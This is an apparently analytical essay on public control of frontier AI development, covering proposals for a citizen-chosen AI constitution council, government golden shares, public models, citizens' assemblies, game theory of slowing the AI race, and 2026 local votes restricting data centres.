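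The Pentagon's power was binding in the sense that a court upheld it and Anthropic could not set it aside, but the public did not exercise that power and could not trigger it. A buyer's interests can also conflict with the public's. For example, an agency that wants to use a surveillance tool is badly placed to judge whether people should be subject to it.

### The People's AI Constitution Council

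Government purchasing would come closer to public input if citizens set the conditions. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposed a way to do this in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (June 2026). He noted that Amodei had raised the idea of letting democratic institutions shape model constitutions but doubted that legislatures could handle the task. Frazier also doubts that Americans would accept Congress's answer. He would give the job to a new body, the People's AI Constitution Council.

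It would work as follows.

1. The government would choose 100 people by lot to represent the country. They would serve for two years.
2. Before their term, they would have three months of briefings on how AI works and then on model constitutions. Experts from government and industry would prepare the material, probably with a central role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models.
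3. Frontier developers, universities and non-profit research groups would submit constitutions. Members of the public could submit one too if they gathered 100,000 electronic signatures.
4. CAISI would check the submissions for gaps and undue risks, and assess how models trained on each one perform. It would not choose between them.
5. The Council would select three constitutions, which would apply for two years. It would not draft its own.
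6. Developers would have to train a model on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts that set this condition.

If advances in AI made a constitution inadequate, CAISI could call the Council back and suggest amendments. The next Council could keep, amend or replace the three constitutions.

This arrangement has clear advantages over the company consultations of 2023 to 2025. Management does not decide when to consult the public, and it cannot ignore the answer and still win the contracts. Officials could enforce the condition by rejecting bids. Losing bidders can usually challenge a federal contract award, so a competitor could complain if an agency bought a model that broke the rule. Ordinary citizens probably could not challenge the award, and a later government could repeal the rule unless Congress had put it into law.

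**Opting out.** Frazier would not legally require developers to take part. He expects few to give up such profitable work, though Anthropic's refusal in February makes this less certain, since it risked losing billions over two restrictions. He also thinks private customers would come to prefer models that meet the Council's standard. But a developer could train only its government model on an approved constitution and sell everyone else a different one, which would be easier than giving up federal sales. Anthropic has already made a separate model, Claude Gov, for security agencies. Frazier accepts that developers could keep offering models trained to other standards.

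Having three approved constitutions also weakens the Council. A company could adopt the least strict of the three, which would then be the real standard. The Council could avoid this by approving a single constitution, but that would give 100 people a great deal of influence over how government AI behaves.

A company or agency could influence the result without bribing anyone. Industry experts would help write the briefings, and developers would supply many of the options. A company with 100 million users could probably collect 100,000 signatures with one notice in its app, while a tenants' group might need months. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, so the president's appointees could influence what counts as an "undue risk". Letting critics help prepare the briefings and letting the Council ask for new options would reduce these dangers. The next section covers citizens' assemblies,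 which provide evidence on how well people chosen by lot resist such pressure.

The president's appointees might also disagree with the Council openly. If the Council chose a constitution that forbids a model to select human targets, Hegseth's memo would still require companies to allow any lawful use, and Frazier doesn't explain which rule would take precedence. The Pentagon might then regard a model's refusals as a supply-chain risk, even though the developer had trained it as the Council asked. Unless Congress settled the conflict in advance, the Council's decision would bind companies but not the government's most powerful buyer.

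The most important limit is that the choice covers only a model's constitution. A company could adopt any of the three constitutions and still train a model to automate AI research. Training tasks, spending and timing also shape a model, so Frazier is only partly right that whoever shapes the constitution shapes the model.

Frazier's method could cover those choices too if Congress changed the condition. For example, federal agencies could buy only from companies that had obtained the Council's consent before any training run above a certain cost. Companies could still opt out, and many more probably would.

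### Golden shares and public stakes

A government could also gain a say in a company's decisions by owning part of it. The usual way is to hold a golden share, which lets its owner veto certain decisions but may carry no right to profits. The British government kept golden shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s.

In June 2025 the US government obtained one in US Steel. It could have blocked the steelmaker's sale to a Japanese competitor, Nippon Steel, on national security grounds, and it accepted the sale in return for the share and other commitments. The company now needs the government's consent to:

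- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh;
- move its legal home, production or jobs abroad;
- cut or delay about $11 billion of investment promised by 2028;
- close or idle its American plants, apart from ordinary temporary stoppages;
- make certain acquisitions.

The government can also appoint one director. Trump or someone he names exercises the veto while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments take over after that. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after the commerce secretary warned that the president would use his powers under the share.

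Several of these vetoes cover upstream decisions in the steel industry, such as how much to invest and which plants to run. A similar share in an AI company could require government consent for training runs above $1 billion, or for any model meant to automate AI research. These vetoes would also be hard to repeal, because Delaware law generally requires a class of shareholders to agree before a company amends its charter in a way that harms their special rights. If the government held a golden share in Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could not use his voting majority to remove its veto without the government's agreement.

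An ordinary public stake, even one worth billions, can give the public much less control than a single share with a veto. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, but it received no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. At Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet, the founders would outvote even a government that kept its voting rights.

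OpenAI proposed another form of public ownership in April 2026, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. The fund would spread AI's profits but would not give citizens a vote on what OpenAI builds. It might make them less willing to slow AI development, because their dividends would depend on it. A government that owned shares would face the same conflict when it regulated the company.

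The US Steel share also puts the public's power in very few hands. Steelworkers in Granite City benefited when the government intervened, but they had no right to demand it, and another president might have let the plant stop. A legislature could instead give an AI company's golden share to an independent body or a citizens' panel. The government would still need something to offer in exchange for the share, as it had when US Steel's owners wanted permission to sell.

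### Publicly built models

A government can pay for its own model instead of influencing a private company. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* argues for a federally funded "public option" that would compete with private models without replacing them. An accountable agency would make the design decisions, including whether to train on copyrighted works and who gets access when computing power runs short. Companies would then have to match or beat the public model on price, quality and ethical practice.

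Switzerland has built a model of this kind. In September 2025 its two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus. They trained it on a public supercomputer using text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which few companies have a commercial reason to support. They published the weights, the training code and details of the data, so outsiders can inspect far more of the work than most developers allow.

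Researchers at these institutions chose the purpose of Apertus. They wanted an open model that others could study and build on, and that respected Swiss data protection and copyright law. Public money gave them a different aim from a company's, and elected politicians oversee the institutions in broad terms. But Swiss citizens did not vote on whether to build the model or what it should be for.

Swiss voters could make that decision themselves, because 100,000 signatures collected within 18 months force a national vote on a constitutional amendment. An amendment could require the state to build a medical model, or forbid it to build one that automates research. It would pass if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons approved it. This would give citizens a binding say over a model's purpose, though a campaign and vote usually take years.

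Control over a public model gives citizens no control over private ones, except through competition. Apertus is a weak competitor so far. Its largest version, with 70 billion weights, was well behind the best commercial models when it came out. A public model that kept up with them would need spending closer to Alphabet's, and taxpayers might reasonably want a vote on that spending too.

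## Citizens' assemblies and the proposal to let one set the pace of AI

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to mirror a population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations or decisions. It involves far fewer people than a national vote but gives them much more time to study the question, which most voters have little reason to do. In September 2026 two prominent advocates of such assemblies proposed a global one to help slow the race to build frontier AI. Governments have already run enough assemblies to show what usually happens to the results.

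### How an assembly works

Organisers usually draw lots twice. To fill 100 seats, for example, a country might post invitations to 20,000 random addresses and get 800 volunteers. A computer then draws 100 of them so that the shares of women, young people, people without degrees and so on match the census. The second draw corrects only for traits the organisers measure. If people who trust the government are more likely to volunteer, and the organisers don't measure trust, the assembly will trust the government more than the country does.

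The members meet over several weekends and are usually paid. They hear from and question experts and campaigners on different sides, and work in small groups with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating. Then they draft proposals and vote. The format varies. In 2024 Taiwan's government sent 200,000 text messages about fraudulent deepfake advertisements and drew 447 people by lot from those who volunteered to meet online at 44 tables. According to Audrey Tang, then the minister for digital affairs, each table of about ten could put forward only ideas that everyone at the table could accept, which ruled out the most drastic proposals. Taiwan's legislature later passed a law on the advertisements.

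Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the campaigning organisation DemNext, said on the podcast Denizen that selection by lot changes people's incentives. Members cannot be re-elected, so they have no campaign to pay for and no donors to please. This removes one route for lobbyists but leaves others, because someone still chooses the experts and writes the question.

Landemore (2023) cited an OECD count of nearly 600 citizens' assemblies and similar processes. DemocracyNext, Chwalisz's organisation, puts the number at over 1,000 in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* (2026), and concedes that they are slow, costly and hard to scale. Most have had only an advisory role.

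### What governments did with the results

**Ireland.** From 1983 the Irish constitution gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. Between November 2016 and April 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, spent five weekends on abortion. In the final ballots, 64 per cent of the members who voted wanted it to be lawful without restriction as to reasons, though they disagreed about the time limit. A parliamentary committee then recommended a limit of 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to repeal the clause, and parliament passed a law permitting abortion by the end of the year.

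Only the referendum had legal force, and voters are free to disagree with an assembly. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that had grown out of a later assembly's work, with 74 per cent voting against one of them. The government had changed the wording before the referendum, so it is hard to tell whether voters were rejecting the assembly's ideas or the government's version of them.

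**France.** The recommendations of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate were not binding, although people often describe them that way. The convention brought together 150 people from October 2019 to June 2020 to find fair ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron promised that, "without filter", he would submit its proposals to parliament or a referendum, or enact them directly as regulations. This was a political promise that no court could enforce. He also could not have promised parliament's consent, because Article 27 of the French constitution voids any binding instruction to a member of parliament.

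The convention produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three: a lower speed limit on motorways, a levy on dividends, and new wording for the constitution's preamble. Ministers and parliament weakened many others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law that passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half.

Counts of the share of proposals adopted differ widely. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies, puts it at more than 60 per cent, or about 90 proposals. The French environmental news site Reporterre counted 10 per cent, or about 15, in spring 2021. Most of the gap probably comes from whether diluted proposals count as adopted. The assembly's members rated the government's handling of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

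Politicians called the French and Irish assemblies. The parliament of Ostbelgien, Belgium's German-speaking region of fewer than 80,000 people, set up a permanent system in 2019. A council of 24 citizens chosen by lot picks subjects and convenes a new assembly of up to 50 people for each. Parliament can reject an assembly's recommendations, but it must discuss them with the members in public and give reasons for any rejection. It can't keep an awkward subject off the agenda by never asking about it, as a company can when it consults its users.

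Paris has had a standing assembly of 100 residents since 2021. Its members drafted a set of measures on homelessness, and the city council adopted them in July 2024. Chwalisz draws lessons from the assembly's collaborative drafting in an essay for *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. If members write text that a council can vote on directly, officials have fewer chances to weaken it, but the elected council still decides whether to adopt it.

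### Whether lay members can judge technical questions

The closest precedent for a public decision about risky research dates from 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work, which splices genes from one species into another. Some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared it would release new diseases, and eminent scientists argued publicly on both sides. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts how the city gave the question to a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board recommended that the research go ahead under safeguards close to those scientists had proposed the year before, and in 1977 the city wrote safeguards into law.

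The city appointed the board's members rather than choosing them by lot, and one successful board proves little. The article's claim that the rules made Cambridge a centre of biotechnology is doubtful, since Harvard and MIT would have attracted the industry anyway. But the board dealt with an upstream decision and mastered a subject on which experts disagreed, and the city could enforce the result.

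Experiments give firmer evidence, particularly Deliberative Polls, which measure participants' opinions before and after discussion without asking them for joint recommendations. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes one on the use of AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. A control group let the researchers separate the effect of the event from that of news everybody saw. Participants learned more about the three uses and became more supportive of AI overall. In Texas in the late 1990s, electricity companies held similar polls on how to meet future demand, and the share of participating customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent.

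One-sided briefings could also change participants' minds, so a change of mind does not show that the reasons for it were good. James Fishkin, who devised the method, and his colleagues have found in several polls that participants who learned most also changed their views most. This suggests information had more influence than social pressure, though people who are open to persuasion may also learn more.

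Discussion without these safeguards can go badly. In 2005 the researchers David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder, Colorado, and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change and other disputed subjects in separate groups. Both sets of groups became more extreme. They had no balanced briefings and no members from the other side. So the evidence supports well-run assemblies of mixed membership, and whoever runs them has a good deal of power.

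*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five American polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But participants in the experiment on public services became keener on AI as they learned about it, so a well-informed assembly on frontier models might not want to slow AI down.

### Two races and a stag hunt

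Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They give their reasons in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), published 11 days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. They argue that the race will continue anyway because it is two races, one between companies within the United States and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials cite the race with China as their main argument against binding rules for the race at home, so ending the race with China would take away the companies' best excuse.

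Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others would get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare for a lead over the others.

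An example with invented numbers shows how much trust this takes. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

A does better by slowing if B slows (10 against 6) and by racing if B races (4 against 0). Either outcome is stable once both sides expect it. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing.

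Expected payoff from slowing: 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*

Expected payoff from racing: 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p*

Slowing is better for A when 10*p* is greater than 4 + 2*p*, which is when *p* is above 0.5. A therefore has reason to slow only if it thinks B is more likely than not to slow.

Inspection can make A more confident that B is slowing. It can also reduce the harm if B cheats, because A finds out early and can start racing again. If early detection raised A's payoff from slowing alone from 0 to 3, A would need to be only 20 per cent confident that B is slowing.

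The more rivals a company has, the more it must trust each of them for slowing to make sense. Suppose a company has seven rivals, each 90 per cent likely to slow, independently of the others, and a single defector spoils the result for everyone. The chance that all seven slow is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent. With the payoffs above, the company should race, even though each rival will probably slow.

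Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance, not coercion. Assurance requires verification and a witness everyone believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but those evaluators would work for the companies and judge them against limits the companies set. A rival government has little reason to trust such evaluators. An assembly of people from many countries, with no stake in any developer, would be a more credible witness.

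### Whether the real race has these payoffs

The stag hunt applies only if both sides value a shared slowdown above winning alone. Some company leaders say they do, but President Trump evidently doesn't. Hendrix reports that he rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". If the payoff from racing alone is 12 instead of 6, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, even with trust and honest witnessing.

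The disagreement depends largely on how dangerous racing seems. Suppose racing alone is worth 12 if it goes well and −20 if it ends in disaster, while a shared slowdown avoids the danger and is worth 10. If the probability of disaster is *d*, racing alone is worth 12 − 32*d*, which is less than 10 once *d* is above about 6 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent therefore faces a stag hunt, while one that puts it at 1 per cent faces a prisoner's dilemma. Both could be reasoning correctly from their own estimates. An assembly might help persuade the second government to take the risk more seriously, but it would first have to decide which experts to believe.

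Penalties can make slowing down rational even when rivals don't trust each other. If racing alone is worth 12, a penalty of 3 for racing turns the dilemma back into a stag hunt with a threshold of 50 per cent, and a penalty of 5 makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow, holds a similar view and thinks restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that do not depend on trust. Companies within one country already have a government that could penalize them all, so the race between American companies needs a law more than a witness. Amodei thinks regulation of every American frontier company would work best.

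Amodei also thinks that developers in democratic countries can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows, according to *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece in Eunews by the campaign group Eumans. Slowing within that lead requires little trust in China, because a country that is a year ahead can give up six months and still be in front. But Amodei wants to protect the lead by continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and the Chinese foreign ministry responded by warning of "vicious competition". A policy meant to make slowing safe for one side can convince the other that it isn't being offered a share of the benefits of cooperation.

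The most common objection is that China would sign an agreement and then race ahead in secret. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, argues that an agreement would slow only the United States, because an authoritarian government would admit no inspectors and satellites cannot detect AI research as they can detect emissions. The claim about detection is too strong, since the largest data centres need enormous amounts of power and very large numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. But finding a data centre doesn't reveal what is running inside it. Inspectors would have to get in, and it is hard to see why Beijing or Washington would open its most sensitive laboratories because an assembly asked. Landemore and Tang offer a witness whom both sides might believe, but she could report only what both sides let her see.

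### What an assembly could decide well

A trusted assembly would be best suited to deciding what AI development is for and how much risk is acceptable, because these are questions of value on which experts have no special authority. Two days before the essay appeared, Tang (2026) told a Japanese television programme that some uses of AI, such as translation tools, should keep accelerating, and that developers should move computing power to them from work whose dangers nobody understands (*2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*). Setting the pace in this sense includes choosing what to build, so the assembly could consider the imagined company's plan to automate AI research as well as its timetable.

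Suppose the assembly decided that no company may train such a model unless the chance of losing control of it is below one in 10,000. Technical evaluators would have to estimate that chance, and their estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. The members could not settle the disagreement, but they could decide in advance whether the company or the objectors bear the burden of proof. If the company bears it, the training run waits until the evaluators agree that it is safe enough, but if the objectors do, the run goes ahead until they can show that it isn't.

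An assembly is badly suited to investigating incidents. OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its models. Convening 150 people takes months, and teaching them to read the logs would take longer. Some of the evidence would also help attackers if it leaked. In an emergency, an official needs authority to stop a training run the same day. The assembly could set the terms of that authority beforehand, including who may halt a run, for how long, and when the official must explain the decision.

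Afterwards, members could review whether the company and the officials had kept to those terms. They would need a factual report from investigators, much as a jury relies on witnesses. An assembly that disbands after six weekends could not carry out this review, but a standing council like Ostbelgien's could call a new assembly every year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on temporary bodies chosen by lot, and argues for more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together.

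Power to stop a training run would also give outsiders a reason to try to influence members. The existing evidence comes mostly from assemblies that advised on questions with far less money at stake, so it is little help in predicting how members would behave if their vote could cost a company billions of dollars.

### Global efforts in 2026

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that a worldwide citizens' assembly could help to govern AI. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that such an assembly was being set up, but that its first subject would be climate.

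Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposed a faster start in three stages. First, chatbots with hundreds of millions of users would ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and AI models would draft a statement from the answers within months. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly, convened by the United Nations, that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

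The first stage depends on the companies whose power the plan is meant to check, and models can distort what people tell them. Landemore mentions an investigation by The Economist which found that models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed in 88 countries. The later stages are meant to correct this, but the early draft could still determine which questions participants discuss. The finished document would not be binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners cite. She expects countries that ignored the document to lose access to joint research and chip supplies. Those penalties would work only if the countries that control the chips, above all the United States, imposed them.

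The UN has so far given seats mainly to governments. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026, and every government could take part on equal terms. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Governments were the only group to put building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If members of the public were represented directly, they might well choose different priorities from their diplomats.

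The United States opposes even this much. When the General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. A separate UN commission on AI, launched days after the Dialogue began, has heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft among its members but nobody from civil society, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

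The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and a global assembly central to these talks. It released a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting, and at the end of July it sent recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops in San Francisco and Washington on a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. Its listed supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly and a few dozen other charities, universities and campaign groups, but no frontier developers or governments.

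No company or state appears to have agreed to follow what a citizens' assembly decides about AI. The promises companies made in September concern evaluators, and Frazier's citizens' council is still a proposal. Ireland turned its assembly's advice into law by holding a referendum, but there is no world electorate to ratify a global assembly's decisions. The assembly's limits would bind developers only where a state adopted them, and Landemore and Tang wanted the assembly to be independent of the two states that matter most.

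## Local votes on data centres

A global assembly would depend on states to carry out its decisions, but many American towns already hold binding votes on data centres, which frontier developers need to train and run their models. These buildings full of servers also handle video streaming, online shopping and much else. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured restrictions in 40 of them, according to National Law Review (2026). Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, puts the average margin at 49 percentage points.

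### What was on the ballot

The measures differed considerably in strength. Most of these examples appear in Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026).

| Type | Example | What it proposed | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Hubbard, Ohio | No new data centres of any size | Yes |
| Power cap | Trenton, Ohio | No new data centres above 25 megawatts | Yes, but perhaps not for a project already under way |
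| Moratorium | Eliot, Maine | A temporary pause on data centres of any size | Yes, until it expires |
| Required public vote | Janesville, Wisconsin | Voters must approve any project above $450 million on a former General Motors site | Yes |
| Advisory question | Monroeville, Ohio | Voters say whether the village should allow data centres | No |

Power caps were the most common type of measure, usually set at 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. This limit permits a conventional data centre but excludes the huge campuses that companies want for frontier models. The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), therefore overstates the result. National Law Review notes that critics see no clear technical basis for the 25-megawatt figure.

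The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under 1,000 people where Applied Digital is building a $3 billion data centre. Harwood's measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings for future large projects. Residents rejected it by 325 votes to 105, according to Xataka's *EEUU ha votado en masa contra los centros de datos*. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported that the mayor and the local chamber of commerce had opposed the measure, and that a councillor feared the company would try to detach its site from the town and take the tax revenue with it.

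Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with a developer. On 1 December, about 65 per cent of its voters approved bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre, which Serverfarm had already begun building, and a 65 per cent cut in its property tax for 30 years. Only about 1,006 people voted. Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) reports an opponent's view that the company's local spending, including $150,000 for the school district, had helped win people over. Another vote is due in North Dakota on 15 December, and Edgerton, Kansas, will vote on a ten-year ban in spring 2027.

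### How land use comes to a public vote

American states let cities and counties control land use, mainly through zoning, which sets what owners may build where. Residents can write a new law and collect signatures to put it to a vote, which is called an initiative, or vote on something the council has already passed, which is called a referendum. A council can also call a vote itself. In Alhambra, California, the council banned data centres and then asked voters to confirm the ban, so that a later council could not lift it without their consent.

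The US Supreme Court removed a major federal objection to such votes in *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), the case about the block of flats. The developer argued that the city had given voters its power over land use without setting a standard for them to apply. The court held that the city had not given voters this power, because the people of Ohio had reserved the power of referendum for themselves in the state constitution. It distinguished a citywide vote from rules it had earlier struck down, which let a few neighbours decide what an owner could build. A developer could still ask a court to overturn the zoning itself as arbitrary.

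Three justices dissented because they thought the owner of a single plot deserved a fair hearing, which an election campaign does not provide. That concern applies more to Janesville, where the new rule covers one site, than to Trenton, where the cap covers every developer.

*Eastlake* permits these votes but gives nobody a right to one. That right comes from state law or a city's charter, and cities often dispute it. In Independence, Missouri, residents tried to force a vote on bonds for a data centre that the Dutch company Nebius was planning. According to Palmer's *Court rules in favor of Independence*, a judge ruled that the city's charter exempts bond issues and specific contracts from such votes.

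Residents of Trenton, Ohio, had 336 signatures for a proposed charter amendment, but their council said they needed 820. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alhambra and Emporia Put Data Center Bans on the November 3 Ballot* (2026), the Supreme Court of Ohio held that 128 were enough, because the state constitution requires signatures equal to a tenth of the votes cast at the last municipal election, not a tenth of eligible voters. The amendment passed with about 80% of the vote.

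### The ban in Ottawa, Kansas

In December 2024 the small city of Ottawa agreed to sell land to the developer Lightfield Energy for a 300-acre data-centre project. Opponents formed a group called Ottawa United in May 2026 and wrote an ordinance proposing a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

Under the Kansas Legislature's *Petition for proposed ordinance* (2023), once enough voters sign a petition for a new ordinance, the city must either pass it unchanged within 20 days or put it to a vote. O'Shea Becker (2026) reported in *Franklin County judge rules data center question will go on November ballot* that the county verified the required 658 signatures in August, but the city commission neither passed the ordinance nor put it to a vote.

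The commission's lawyer had advised that the ordinance was administrative. Kansas residents can use a petition to pass legislative ordinances, which set new policy, but not administrative ones, which carry out existing policy. The lawyer argued that the ban would interfere with the city's existing zoning plans. Two residents sued, and a judge put the question on the ballot while he considered the case. In October he ruled that the ban was legislative because the city's land-use code did not mention data centres, according to O'Shea Becker's *Ottawa residents win case against city*. On 3 November, 71.85 per cent of voters approved the ban.

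For the next ten years the commission cannot repeal or amend the ban without another public vote, and the mayor cannot veto it. Facebook's users had no such protection for their right to vote. Ottawa's residents had also shown that they could sue the city and win.

But the ban probably didn't stop an active project. The city had already ended its contract in September with Lightfield, which had not submitted the agreements it owed. Campaigners carried on in case another company was interested. According to O'Shea Becker in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*, the city manager said afterwards that the ban would affect Ottawa's chances of attracting the more advanced developments coming to the region.

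Voters in Emporia, also in Kansas, passed a stricter ten-year ban under the same law, but it is not yet in force. It covers data centres that need more than 10 megawatts of power or 100,000 gallons of water a day. Before the election, a court suspended the ordinance's legal effect while it considers whether residents could propose it by petition. The city was still waiting for the ruling after the vote, according to Holzman's *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers*.

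### Vested rights and state override

A new local law often comes too late for a project that already has approval. American courts protect a developer's vested right to finish a project under the rules that applied when it began. In many states, a developer gains this right by having a permit and spending substantial money or starting work in good faith. In others, filing a complete application is enough. The rule is fair to builders who relied on a city's promise, but it rewards companies that start before residents find out.

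Ohio's votes will test this rule. In Trenton, the property company Prologis has begun work on a large data centre and says the new cap does not affect it. Nick Owens, a lawyer who helped with the campaign, told WCPO that Prologis had only prepared the site and might not have secured its rights (*Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*). He said Ohio's courts have not settled when a project of this size gains them. In Piqua, voters passed a 25-megawatt limit a year after the city approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta, and the city does not know whether the limit applies to that project.

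A lawsuit can also make a ban expensive. The developer Thor Equities sued Urbana, Ohio, in June over a moratorium and zoning changes that blocked its data centre. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that the company has offered the city $50 million to settle, and that losing the case could cost the city more than $100 million. Residents still voted in November to ban data centres above 7.5 megawatts.

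States can also override local bans, because cities get their powers from the state. In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, inside the city. The following spring, the Texas legislature took away the city's power to do so. On data centres, some states have supported local control or imposed limits themselves. South Dakota passed a law that lets local governments regulate or ban data centres, according to MultiState, and New York became the first to impose a statewide moratorium, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

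### How much computing capacity the votes affect

Local bans seem to have delayed only a small part of planned construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed three developments totalling 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts that companies expected to bring into service by 2027. American capacity under construction also grew by 48 per cent between December 2025 and June 2026, according to a property firm's estimate in The Standard's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026). November's votes came too late to affect either figure.

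The effect appears much larger when cancelled projects are counted. Xataka cites an estimate by the news and research company Heatmap that local opposition has led to the cancellation of projects worth more than $260 billion. The data centre in Harwood will cost $3 billion and have a capacity of 280 megawatts. At that price, $260 billion would buy about 24 gigawatts, ten times the capacity that Tom's Hardware says the bans delayed.

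The two figures measure different things. If a developer withdraws because of protests before a ban passes, Heatmap's total would include the project, but a count of delays caused by bans probably would not. The conversion is also rough, because only some project prices include expensive AI chips. Developers often propose more sites than they need, so some of the cancelled projects might never have gone ahead. The true loss of capacity is probably between the two figures, and most of it may be temporary.

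An analyst told The Standard that developers facing restrictions in Ohio would probably build elsewhere. Events in Aurora, Colorado, suggest this can happen quickly. On 23 November the city learned that Vantage had dropped a 500-megawatt project there, and the council voted for a moratorium covering much of the city. Microsoft had applied to build another data centre hours before the moratorium took effect, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026). The council also left land further east open to data centres.

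Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the usual cap. Small sites suit answering customers' questions better than training a frontier model, which needs a very large number of chips constantly exchanging data. The restrictions may also help companies that already have plenty of capacity. National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will become more valuable because they will face less new competition.

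### What the voters decided, and what they could not

Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water, noise, pollution and the loss of farmland, although some objected to AI itself, according to HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026). Many were angry about secrecy. News From The States (2026) reported that Emporia voted to annex 1,000 acres for a data centre the day after the public heard of the project. In Janesville, a campaigner told Daily Sabah's *Midterms show Americans firm in stopping data center mushrooming* that some voters simply wanted more transparency.

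None of these measures lets voters choose what a model is for. Ottawa's cap would exclude a large data centre whether it was meant for medical research or for automating AI research, and either project could go to another town. Emporia's ordinance explicitly covers AI training facilities but does not distinguish between models.

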